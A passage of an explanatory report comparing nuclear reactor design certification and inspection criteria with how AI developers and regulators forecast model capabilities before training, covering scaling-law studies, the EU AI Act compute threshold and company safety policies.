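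The depressurisation valves, for example, were tested at a facility at Casaccia in Italy that had full-size piping for the first three stages. Only one of the two valves in each stage was real, and an opening of a suitable size stood in for the other. NRC staff accepted this partly because the design's acceptance criteria required later tests of the valves that a plant would use. Other criteria limit the flow resistance of the pipes from the emergency tanks. The accident analysis programs assume a certain resistance, and the builder has to show that the real pipes are consistent with it.

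Meeting most of these criteria shows that the plant matches the model's assumptions, not that the model correctly predicts an accident. If the model leaves out an important effect, a plant can meet every criterion and still behave differently from the prediction.

The rules also limit what opponents can argue after construction. Parler explained that a hearing at that stage would require initial evidence that the plant had failed to meet at least one criterion. Anyone who thought the criteria were inadequate would have to file a separate petition. This protects a company from defending an approved design again after paying to build it. It also makes the original list of criteria very important, since omissions are hard to challenge later.

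### Vogtle Units 3 and 4

The first AP1000s in the United States are Units 3 and 4 of the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The NRC issued their combined licences in February 2012. Each licence originally had more than 800 ITAAC items, but later amendments merged many of them, leaving 398 for Unit 3 and 364 for Unit 4. A licensee can therefore change criteria that were fixed in advance, but only with the NRC's approval.

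Southern Nuclear, which operates the plant, sent the NRC a notice as it completed each item, explaining how the result met the criterion. NRC inspectors reviewed the notices and examined a selection of the work directly. The company could not load fuel into a unit until the NRC found that the unit met every criterion. The NRC made that finding for Unit 3 on 3 August 2022, and fuel loading started that October. It made the finding for Unit 4 on 28 July 2023, and fuel loading started in August.

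In 2021, NRC inspectors reported that some safety-related electrical cables at Unit 3 lacked the required separation, which is meant to keep a single fire or fault from disabling both equipment and its backup. Southern Nuclear had to correct the work. A program that simulates accidents would not have caught this mistake, because it models the plant as designed.

Unit 3 met all 398 criteria but still had trouble during start-up. In January 2023, its owners disclosed that some cooling-system piping had vibrated during start-up testing and needed more support. The reactor sustained its first chain reaction in March and entered commercial operation at the end of July. Similar vibration then appeared during Unit 4's start-up tests and helped delay its commercial operation until April 2024. The vibration was repairable and did not cast doubt on the accident calculations, but it occurred in both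 units despite the approved design and the completed checklist.

A more serious error had emerged during the review of a proposed AP1000 plant in Levy County, Florida. The certified design assumed that most of the steam condensing on the containment shell would run back into the storage tank and keep the heat exchanger under water, but more of this water would drip off or collect elsewhere than the analysis had allowed. Westinghouse ran new tests and added gutters and drainpipes to return more of it, and Vogtle adopted the change. The mistake was in predicting where water would go when it met brackets and ledges on a very large steel wall, not in the physics of condensation, which was well understood. A scaled-down test can easily miss that kind of detail.

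### The steam generator question left out of NuScale's certification

The NRC can also certify a design while excluding a prediction it does not trust. NuScale, an Oregon company, designed a 50-megawatt reactor module that relies on natural circulation even in normal operation. The NRC certified the design in January 2023 but left three issues unresolved. One concerned radiation shielding in parts of the plant, and another concerned possible leaks from a system that monitors gas in the containment. The third concerned the steam generators, where hot reactor water boils a separate supply of water to make steam for the turbine.

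In most pressurised water reactors this separate water supply boils outside the tubes, but in NuScale's design it boils inside long coiled tubes. If the flow into one tube falls, more of its water turns to steam, which changes the tube's resistance and can make the flow surge back. Engineers call this cycle a density-wave oscillation. The flow may briefly reverse, and repeated cycles could damage the tubes, which keep radioactive reactor water away from the turbine.

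NuScale had tested coiled tubes at the Piacenza laboratory that housed SPES-2, but the NRC concluded that the company had not adequately supported its method for predicting these oscillations and the forces they would put on the tubes. The certification therefore neither approves the method nor settles whether the tubes would stay intact during the oscillations. A company applying to build the certified plant would have to resolve both matters in its licence application, where opponents could contest them.

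For the AP1000, by contrast, the NRC asked for more tests before it would certify the design, probably because more of the safety case depended on the missing answer. If steam carried too much water out of an AP1000, the core could become uncovered, so it would have made little sense to certify the emergency cooling without settling that question. The NRC could set NuScale's tube question aside more easily, but a buyer may then assume that "certified" means the NRC has approved the whole design, when one of its main components still needs work.

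NuScale later submitted a separate method for predicting when the oscillations begin. In May 2025, the NRC approved a 77-megawatt version of the module under a different procedure.

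## How well AI capabilities have been forecast before training

Westinghouse used small rigs to check the computer programs that predicted how a full-size reactor would behave. AI developers also use small versions, but they predict the large model's performance with a scaling law instead of a program based on physical laws. OpenAI and Meta have each described how this worked for a flagship model, and researchers have since tested the approach on many smaller models, with mixed results.

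### GPT-4: a loss and a programming score

The best-documented early case is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI made two forecasts about its language model GPT-4, using smaller models trained in similar ways.

In one forecast, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code, which it had kept out of the training data. OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using partial results. OpenAI reported that the curve predicted the final loss "with high accuracy" but didn't give a figure for the error.

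The other forecast was for HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI found that the logarithm of the pass rate, averaged over a group of problems, roughly followed a power law in the computation C:

−(average log pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

In an invented example, the left side is 2.0 for a model trained with a thousandth of the planned computation, which corresponds to a typical pass rate of about 14%. If k is 0.15, a thousand times more computation divides 2.0 by about 2.8, and the typical pass rate rises to 49%. Extrapolating this far makes the forecast sensitive to small errors in the slope, k. The rate would be only 42% if the true k were 0.12, and 56% if it were 0.18.

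OpenAI registered its HumanEval predictions before GPT-4's training ended, using only information available before training began. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The smaller models behind the predictions had used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation. OpenAI described the predictions for the third-easiest group as very accurate and most of the others as almost as good, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. OpenAI again gave no numerical error.

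The method works only for problems that small models sometimes solve. Very low pass rates are hard or impossible to estimate, so OpenAI used problems that every model in the comparison had solved at least once in many attempts. But a regulator would most want a warning about an ability that small models do not show at all. EASA had a similar concern when it refused to trust an airflow program for antenna covers because the program had been checked only on cases without shock waves.

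OpenAI also gave an example of a capability that it considered hard to predict. A task called Hindsight Neglect tests whether a model judges a bet by its expected value rather than its outcome. For example, a bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $10 is bad even if it happens to win, because it loses $89 on average. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the model first sees examples in which every good bet won and every bad bet lost, and then has to judge a bet whose outcome was misleading. Earlier models had done worse on this task as they got larger, so extrapolating from them would have suggested a further decline, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

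### Llama 3: a science test in two steps

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta forecast the score of its largest Llama 3 model on ARC Challenge, a set of school-level multiple-choice science questions. To make the forecast, Meta trained small models using between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² arithmetic operations each. Training the largest Llama 3 model took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, about 3,800 times as many as the largest of these small models.

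Meta first related computation to the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer. It then fitted an S-shaped curve relating that probability to the share of questions the model answers correctly. For the second step, it added models from the older Llama 2 family, which were trained with more computation than the small models but on different data. The 3,800-fold gap in computation applies fully only to the first step, because the Llama 2 models helped show how the curve continues beyond the small models.

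Meta wrote that the forecast only slightly underestimated the final score, but it gave no figure for the error and showed the result for only one benchmark. It also did not say whether it had recorded the forecast before training, although the method would have allowed that. The forecast came from small models that Meta ran mainly to choose the flagship's size. Those runs suggested 402 billion parameters, and Meta chose 405 billion. An underestimate does little harm in product planning, but it would be more dangerous than an overestimate in a forecast of how well a model can attack computer networks.

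### Predicting the score directly or through the loss

Each of Meta's two steps can add error. If a score rises by 2 percentage points for every 0.01 fall in loss, an error of 0.03 in the loss forecast shifts the predicted score by 6 points, even when the curve that converts loss to score is exact.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, tried to predict scores directly from computation. They write Q for the score, between 0 and 1, and fit:

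−log Q = A / C^α

For multiple-choice tests, they first remove the effect of guessing:

Q′ = (Q − Q_guess) / (1 − Q_guess)

Suppose a model answers 40% of four-option questions correctly. Guessing would give 25%, so Q′ is (0.40 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or 0.20, and −log Q′ is about 1.61. If α is 0.2, ten times the computation lowers −log Q′ to about 1.02. Q′ is then about 0.36, and the expected score is about 52%.

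The group ran 130 experiments, training models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens (pieces of text), and measured scores on twelve benchmarks. It fitted the curves to the smaller runs and predicted the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger. The errors averaged 2.0 percentage points and ranged from 0.5 on the science questions in SciQ to 5.6 on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K.

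Krajewski and colleagues also compared four methods by relative error. A prediction of 51% for a true score of 50% has a relative error of 2%.

| Method | Average relative error on the larger runs |
| --- | --- |
| Direct, simple power law | 1.96% |
| Direct, curve with one bend | 2.71% |
| Through loss, then an S-curve | 6.35% |
| Through loss, then a straight line | 6.67% |

The direct route did better here, but how much better is uncertain, because elsewhere in the same paper the simple power law has an average error of 4.72%. On ARC Challenge, the two-step S-curve fitted the smaller runs better than the bent direct curve did but predicted the larger runs less well, so a developer who chose between them by fit would have picked the less accurate forecast.

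The conditions for this success were fairly narrow. Krajewski and colleagues excluded runs that scored less than 5 points above guessing from the power-law fit, because those results were too noisy. When they trained models on C4, a collection of web text, instead of a mixture that included code and mathematics, scores on code and mathematics stayed near chance. They also warn that their curves apply to one way of training and that later training could change the scores. The forecasts extended less than seven times beyond the fitted runs, compared with 3,800 times for Llama 3.

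### How far ahead a curve stays reliable

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested longer extrapolations. They used Pythia, a family of eight models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters, including versions saved at different points in training. The models wrote answers to mathematics problems, a task on which performance is harder to predict than on four-option multiple-choice questions. The researchers fitted a curve only to models trained with less compute and used it to predict the pass rate of the model trained with the most. They then repeated this with more models included in the fit.

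On GSM8K, the forecasts became reliable only when the largest model in the fit had used at least about 1% of the target model's computation. The error then settled at about 10% of the logarithm of the pass rate. For a true pass rate of 20%, the prediction would fall between about 17% and 23.5%. With only smaller models, the errors were larger and the fitted constants varied a lot between fits.

The group also tried basing predictions on the probability a model assigns to a correct written solution. The constants of the fitted curve barely changed, even when the largest model used to fit it took about 100,000 times less compute than the target. But the final predictions were about as accurate as those based on compute alone, so stable constants don't necessarily make predictions more accurate.

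OpenAI's HumanEval forecast for GPT-4 covered a 1,000-fold gap, ten times the 100-fold limit from Pythia. OpenAI had spent much of the GPT-4 project making its training methods behave predictably at different sizes, and it made predictions only for problems with measurable pass rates. How far a forecast can reliably extend probably depends on how well the developer controls its training, so a regulator could not safely use either figure as a general rule.

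### Tasks that do not follow a smooth curve

The best-known sceptical result comes from *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025), which re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Scores improved smoothly as loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the rest, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped around, showed no trend, or stayed low and then rose suddenly.

Small changes in the experiment also changed the trend. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two datasets, C4 and RedPajama. On CoQA, a question-answering test, which dataset seemed better depended on whether they measured loss on web text or on program code. They also compared two research groups' results on ten shared tasks and showed clear differences on three. On CommonsenseQA, one group's scores rose and fell while the other's followed a clean curve. The groups had used different numbers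 of answer choices, among other differences.

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) cites Lourie and colleagues as finding that only a minority of such scaling laws extrapolate reliably. That goes a little beyond the evidence, because Lourie and colleagues sorted existing results by the shape of their curves and did not test predictions of larger models' scores. Some irregular curves may also become regular over a wider range. On the reading test BoolQ, one group's results showed no trend because its models were too similar in loss, but the other group's results covered a wider range and did show one.

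The 39% figure is still a serious problem for forecasting one particular ability. A developer can't know from a smooth average over many tasks that the trend for any one of them is smooth. Lourie and colleagues advise researchers to check for a predictable trend in each task and each experimental set-up before relying on it.

### Forecasts that begin during training

Two studies from 2026 report smaller errors, but their forecasts used data from part of the training run. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on 144 training runs, each with scores on 66 tasks, to predict how a language model's scores would change. For a new run, the network used the scores from the first 20% of training to predict the rest. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the usual method of fitting an S-curve that maps loss to score.

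The comparison favored the S-curve because Hu and colleagues gave it the true loss at each later point, so its 3.56-point error came entirely from converting loss to score. A developer that also had to forecast the loss would probably do worse, which supports the case against the two-step route. The S-curve's errors were about four times as large on model families unlike those used to fit it as on new runs of familiar models.

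Hu and colleagues also tested their method's uncertainty estimates, which few of the other studies did, so readers can check whether its forecasts are overconfident. The range meant to contain 80% of the true scores contained 77.6%. This is a much weaker statement than the 95/95 bounds of nuclear licensing, and the method was trained on models with at most a billion parameters.

Patel and colleagues fed the model under study solutions written by experts or by strong models, and recorded measures such as how often its top choice for the next piece of text matched the solution. Such measures can reveal partial understanding in a model that still gets every final answer wrong. Their error was roughly half that of existing methods when they extrapolated from early points in a training run to later ones with up to 18 times the computation.

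They also ranked 18 existing reasoning models on tasks not used in the fitting. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the true order and 0 is no relation, their measures scored 0.81 and ordinary loss scored 0.36. Loss on general text is therefore a poor guide to which model reasons better.

One of their experiments did come before the target model was trained. They used very small models to predict which of 25 text collections would produce the best model with a billion parameters. This helps a developer choose training data, but it predicts only how the collections rank. A regulator would need to know how capable the best model would be.

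A forecast made a fifth of the way through training is still useful, because the developer could stop a run that seemed likely to produce a dangerous model. By then, though, the developer has paid for part of the run and already has a partly trained model.

### Why the studies disagree

The optimistic and pessimistic studies mostly tested different things. Krajewski and colleagues predicted a short distance ahead on benchmarks where their models already scored above chance. Lourie and colleagues included any task from the earlier study, even those where the models showed no progress. The success rate will be higher when researchers only extrapolate tasks that already show a clear trend.

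Poor documentation makes the disagreements harder to settle. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) reviewed more than 50 papers on scaling and found that most left out details needed to reproduce the fitted curves. The equation, training method and fitting procedure can each change the conclusion.

Researchers also ran most of these tests after the results were known. They held back the larger models' results while fitting the curve, which is a fair check on the arithmetic, but they could see all the results when deciding what to test. Krajewski and colleagues, for example, chose their formula partly because they had noticed in early exploration that the points lay close to a line. This is good, ordinary scientific practice, but it is a weaker test than a blind prediction.

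Of the forecasts described here, only OpenAI's two for GPT-4 clearly qualify as blind. The company chose to publish these examples, and two successes are weak evidence of how often such forecasts fail. A useful record would have to include every forecast a developer registered, whether or not it came true.

### What further training can add

A forecast made before training usually predicts a model's capabilities at the end of the main training run. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and reason, and give it tools. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tried to include the effect of this later training. They collected scores for about 7,000 model versions on six benchmarks. For each amount of computation in the main run, they estimated a score that 98% of the finished models do not exceed.

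At 10²⁴ operations, the level models could reach after later training was 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on a set of hard mathematics problems. Before that training, models were already close to the level they could reach on knowledge tests, but far below it on mathematics and instruction following. A forecast of a model's performance before later training would therefore have missed much of what it could achieve on those two kinds of task.

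The group tested whether the levels lasted by fitting them to models from one period and checking them against models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of models at or below the line stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. An error of 2 points can mean that 4% of models exceed the line, twice the intended 2%. In mathematics, newer models kept exceeding the old line with the same amount of computation because methods had improved.

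An upper level is more useful than an average for judging danger, because a regulator worries about the most capable model that a given amount of computation could produce. But the developers with the best methods are the most likely to be in the top 2%. The group compared periods only where their ranges of computation overlapped, so its test does not cover models larger than any before them.

### One model with two scores

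The same finished model can also get very different scores depending on its harness, the software that controls which tools the model can use and what information it keeps between steps. ARC-AGI-3, which is unrelated to the ARC science questions, is a set of puzzle games with no stated rules. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it in November 2026 with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard harness it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

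A forecaster who had predicted 85% without naming a harness would have been about 15 points too high or too low, depending on which harness was used. Either error is several times the average error of about 2 points in the studies of scaling curves.

The earlier GPT-6 Astra had shown a similar gap, scoring 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapted one. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The adapted one also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work. The higher score cost $19,000 and the lower one $26,000. OpenAI used the 99.9% score to announce an era of artificial general intelligence, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

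The low scores of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had earlier puzzled OpenAI's staff. The Decoder gives the model's score on the official harness as 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes switching on the same two features, retained reasoning and condensed context. With the new settings, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. Nobody had retrained the model, so a forecast based on training computation could have included the improvement only if the forecaster had also predicted the change in settings.

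OpenAI argues that a benchmark always measures the set-up as well as the model, while ARC Prize wants one standard set-up so that comparisons are fair. Both positions are reasonable. The standard score is better for comparing two companies' models, but the higher score matters more for judging danger, because a determined attacker would look for the best available set-up.

When Schaeffer and colleagues let the Pythia models try each problem more times, the exponent in their fitted curve roughly tripled. A forecast of a pass rate therefore has to include the number of attempts the model will get.

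### A trend that underestimated a new model

People outside a company usually can't see its small training runs, so they can only extend the trend in published scores over time. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026, Epoch reported that the best score on the index had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

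Two months later, *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, beating the earlier trend. GPT-6 Astra had set the previous record of 169 after its release in early September. At 14 points a year, the record would have risen by fewer than 3 points in the roughly ten weeks between the two releases, but it rose by 5. Later that month, Epoch reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the new record, so the jump was not limited to one company.

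The forecast that was too low in November extrapolated a trend over time. Nobody had fitted a curve to Anthropic's smaller models and predicted 174, so this was not a failed pre-training forecast. A trend over time also combines the effects of larger training runs, better methods and better harnesses, and it can change when any of them speeds up. But a regulator without access to a developer's data would have to use this kind of forecast.

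### Dangerous abilities and agents

None of these forecasts concerned a dangerous ability, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, or predicted before training how well a model would carry out a long task as an agent using tools. In its 2023 report, OpenAI said it planned to register predictions "across various capabilities" before large training runs, and hoped this would become common in the field. The later studies have mainly used ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming.

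A capability is hard to forecast when small models all fail at the task. Patel and colleagues note that small models and early versions of large ones can have indistinguishable scores on hard reasoning tasks, which leaves no trend to fit. Measuring partial progress through expert solutions might help, but Patel and colleagues have not shown that it predicts a dangerous ability before training.

Small forecasting errors also grow when a task has many steps. If an agent has to complete 50 steps in a row and succeeds at each one 95% of the time, it finishes about 8% of its attempts. At 99% per step, it finishes about 61%. An error of 4 percentage points in the per-step forecast therefore changes the forecast for the whole task by about 53 points. This calculation is too simple because real agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes, but a forecaster would then also have to predict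 how good the agent is at correcting them.

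## What AI rules now ask for before a model is trained

The European Union attaches a legal duty to the prediction AI developers make, before training a model, of how much computation the training will use. Some rules and company policies also call for forecasts of what the finished model will be able to do, but a wrong capability forecast usually has milder consequences.

### The EU's compute threshold

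The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk". They must test these models, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A model belongs to this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Capabilities are hard to judge before training, but a company can calculate how many arithmetic operations the training will take. Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. Meta used almost four times as many for the largest Llama 3 model.

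The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model passes the threshold or after "it becomes known that it will be met". Companies have to reserve chips well before a large training run, so they can usually know in advance whether the model will pass the threshold. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), they should therefore estimate the total computation before the run starts. If the estimate is above the threshold, the company must notify the Commission. If it is below, the company should keep track of its computation and notify the Commission if the total is later on course to pass the threshold.

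The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. It has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

The Commission accepts any sound method of estimation and describes two. One starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the total number of operations, N is the number of chips, L is the running time in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed in operations per second, and U is the share of that speed the company expects to achieve. For example, if 5,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second run for 70 days at 40% of that speed, they perform about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

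The other method starts from the model's design:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training a model takes roughly 6 × P × D operations, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. For each token, training uses roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to improve it. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

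The estimate must be accurate to within 30%, in the company's best judgement, and the company must document its assumptions. A company that estimates 0.8 × 10²⁵ could therefore end up at 1.04 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold, and still be within the allowed error, which is a good reason to keep counting during training. A 30% error in computation has little effect on the predicted loss. If α in the scaling law is 0.05, using 30% more computation lowers the part of the loss above the floor by only about 1.3%.

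Deciding which computation to count is harder than adding it up. The total includes fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic training data, even data the company discards. It leaves out experiments that only informed the staff and the training of a "parent" model whose outputs the company uses to teach a smaller one. A small model with a very capable parent can therefore be more capable than one would expect from its own total.

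The compute estimate carries the lightest of the three degrees of legal weight, an obligation to report. The extra duties apply only once the model meets the legal condition. But if a company fails to report, the Commission can itself classify the model and fine the company.

### Arguing that a large model poses no systemic risk

EU law allows a company to use a capability forecast at one point, when it notifies regulators of a model that exceeds the threshold. The company may argue along with its notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. It has to prove this, and the European Commission asks it to include what it knows about the model's "achieved or anticipated capabilities", including forecast benchmark scores, such as those from scaling laws. If training hasn't started, a forecast may be the company's only evidence of performance.

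The Commission then considers whether the model is among the most advanced at the time of notification. It won't accept the argument that planned safeguards will make a capable model harmless. The company's duties continue while the Commission decides, so the company can't delay them by filing a weak argument.

If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties no longer apply. The forecast has the middle degree of legal weight here, because a regulator relies on it to let the company go ahead on easier terms. The decision is provisional, like a reactor's construction permit. The company must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if it learns that its information was substantially wrong or incomplete. A model that scored far above its forecast would presumably require a new notification, though the guidelines set no threshold for the size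 of the error.

The Commission sets a weak standard of evidence for forecasts. It allows a 30% error in the compute estimate but sets no tolerance for the predicted scores, and it does not ask how accurate the company's earlier forecasts were. Companies also have an incentive to underestimate a model's capabilities, which is the dangerous direction for an error, because only a company that predicts low scores can escape the duties.

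The Commission can add benchmarks to the legal test as technology changes. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes doing this by combining scores from many existing benchmarks into a few measures of general capability. These measures could replace the compute threshold for finished models, but someone would still have to predict the scores of a model that doesn't exist yet.

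### Forecasts under the EU Code of Practice

Companies can show that they meet the extra duties by following a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The code asks each company that signs to divide every serious risk into tiers based on what a model can do. The company must then estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier that any of its models has reached.

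For example, a company whose best model can help a beginner exploit known software flaws would have to estimate when it will have one that can break into a well-defended network unaided. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys or on forecasts made with other companies, but it must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. The estimate goes in the company's safety framework, which must be ready within four weeks of notifying the Commission. A company that notifies at the last permitted moment would therefore have to finish its framework within six weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, probably while the model is still in training.

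Companies also have to tell the EU's AI Office how the capabilities of their more advanced future models may differ from those of current ones, and describe any scaling laws that suggest new ways to improve models.

The Code has no penalty for a forecast that turns out wrong, and one of its opening principles is that information about future developments is "subject to change". The company has to keep its framework up to date, reassess it at least once a year after releasing a model, and record what it changed and why. An official could use these records to assess how accurate each company's forecasts have been, but the Code doesn't require anyone to. The timeline forecasts have the least legal weight, less than a reactor's cooling calculation. The reactor rule sets the size of error that an operator must report promptly, while the Code doesn't define a significant error in a forecast.

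Two other provisions could give forecasts more force. A company must apply a safety margin when it judges whether a risk is acceptable, and Samwald and colleagues say the margin should reflect the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", among other things. A company whose earlier assessments were too low should use a larger margin next time. A company must also act before continuing if it can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable, so a forecast could delay development. However, the company makes this judgement itself, whereas the NRC decides whether a reactor can be built.

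### Company checkpoints

AI companies had set their own testing intervals before the EU duties applied. They measured these in "effective compute", the computation used in training, adjusted for better methods. If a new method gets the same result with half the computation, computation used with that method counts double. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, called for new tests after every fourfold increase. OpenAI's first framework, three months later, called for them after every doubling. In May 2024, Google DeepMind said it aimed to test after every sixfold increase.

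Anthropic combined its checkpoints with a safety margin. Its tests were meant to give a warning while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute below a dangerous level. A model that narrowly avoided the warning could then grow fourfold in effective compute before the next test and still be a factor of 1.5 below that level. But to set the warning threshold correctly, Anthropic had to predict what a model could do with six times as much effective compute.

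In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin, because its techniques could not give "confident buffer predictions". It had used observations and rough predictions instead. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly, but said it might need quantitative predictions in future. Some of its tests had also lacked basic elicitation methods, such as letting the model reason step by step, so a prediction may have started from too low an estimate of the model's capabilities.

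Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The current version (2026) took effect in July and relies on published risk reports and safety goals. Anthropic calls the goals public targets, "not hard commitments", and says it can't yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold.

The policy still uses forecasts in its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Anthropic would consider this threshold crossed if it sees or expects progress at twice the normal rate, and automation is a plausible cause. It could therefore declare the threshold crossed before the acceleration had happened. In Anthropic's example, effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, so doubling the rate would bring two years' growth in one, or 9 × 9 = 81 times.

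*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, argues that it is better for Anthropic to admit its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. It also points out that the new reports still depend largely on what Anthropic says about itself. Both points seem right. The sixfold margin offered little protection because nobody could calculate it, but it at least gave outsiders a number to ask about.

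A forecast is also hard to score if nobody can measure the result. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its finished model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also revised their frameworks. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists OpenAI's second version, dated April 2025, and Google DeepMind's third, dated September 2025. OpenAI's second version requires safeguards before release for models with "High" capability, and during development for those with "Critical" capability. Google DeepMind has adopted alert levels that are meant to show when a model might reach a dangerous capability before the next round of tests. This short-range forecast is easier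 to make than one that covers a whole new training run.

In June 2025, OpenAI also made a public forecast, saying it expected upcoming models to reach its High threshold in biology. The next month, as a precaution, it treated its ChatGPT agent as having reached that threshold, though it had no definitive evidence of this. The forecast gave OpenAI a reason to prepare safeguards early, but without that evidence it is impossible to say whether the forecast was correct.

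A company policy does not by itself give a forecast legal weight, because the company can change the policy. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy in less than three years.

### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining, the main training run, gives a model most of its general abilities. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable.

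Amodei said the training delay was meant to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend), and that no incident had prompted it. The decision makes little sense unless Anthropic expects the next model to be more capable and therefore more dangerous, so it involved at least an informal forecast. But Amodei did not justify the delay by predicting that the model would reach a certain score or cross a certain threshold, so outsiders will have no stated prediction to compare with the finished model.

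The delay came at a sensible point, before Anthropic had paid for the run. But Anthropic set the conditions itself and can decide when it has met them, so the decision has no legal weight.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days (median estimate). The effect may be this small partly because Anthropic's smaller-scale research is continuing in the meantime.

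### US access to finished models

The American approach starts later. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. By then the model exists, so the government can test it and doesn't need a forecast. The framework therefore gives capability forecasts none of the three degrees of legal weight.

The order says it does not create a licensing requirement, but the government has already blocked models by other means. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

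The missing element is approval regulation, as defined in *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024). Under this system, which is used for new medicines, the regulator requires tests and uses the results to decide whether the company may take the next step. The regulator's power to refuse gives companies a reason to test more thoroughly and follow its methods. The US framework doesn't formally require tests, but the withdrawal in June showed that the government could still stop a model. In early November, officials were still refusing to disclose details of the framework, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026). A company can't prepare good evidence without knowing what the government will accept.

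Testing a finished model avoids the errors of forecasting, but it can't prevent harm during training or internal use by the developer. Justice Douglas's objection to the Fermi 1 permit also applies, since the developer has by then already spent the money to train the model.

### What if capability comes from somewhere else?

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that most rules for advanced AI are based on the assumption that models improve mainly because companies use more computation and data in pretraining, and that this may stop being true. The assumption has been convenient for regulators because large training runs need scarce chips, only a few companies can afford them, and scaling laws roughly predict the results.

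In January 2025, when Caputo was writing, there were reports that leading companies had been disappointed by their latest large pretraining runs. "Reasoning" models, meanwhile, were improving by using more computation to answer each question. If progress shifted to such methods, a threshold based on training computation would miss some of the most capable models. More companies might also reach the frontier, and regulators would have trouble watching them all. Caputo thought the 10²⁵ threshold would matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because it gives officials a clear line for deciding which models to examine.

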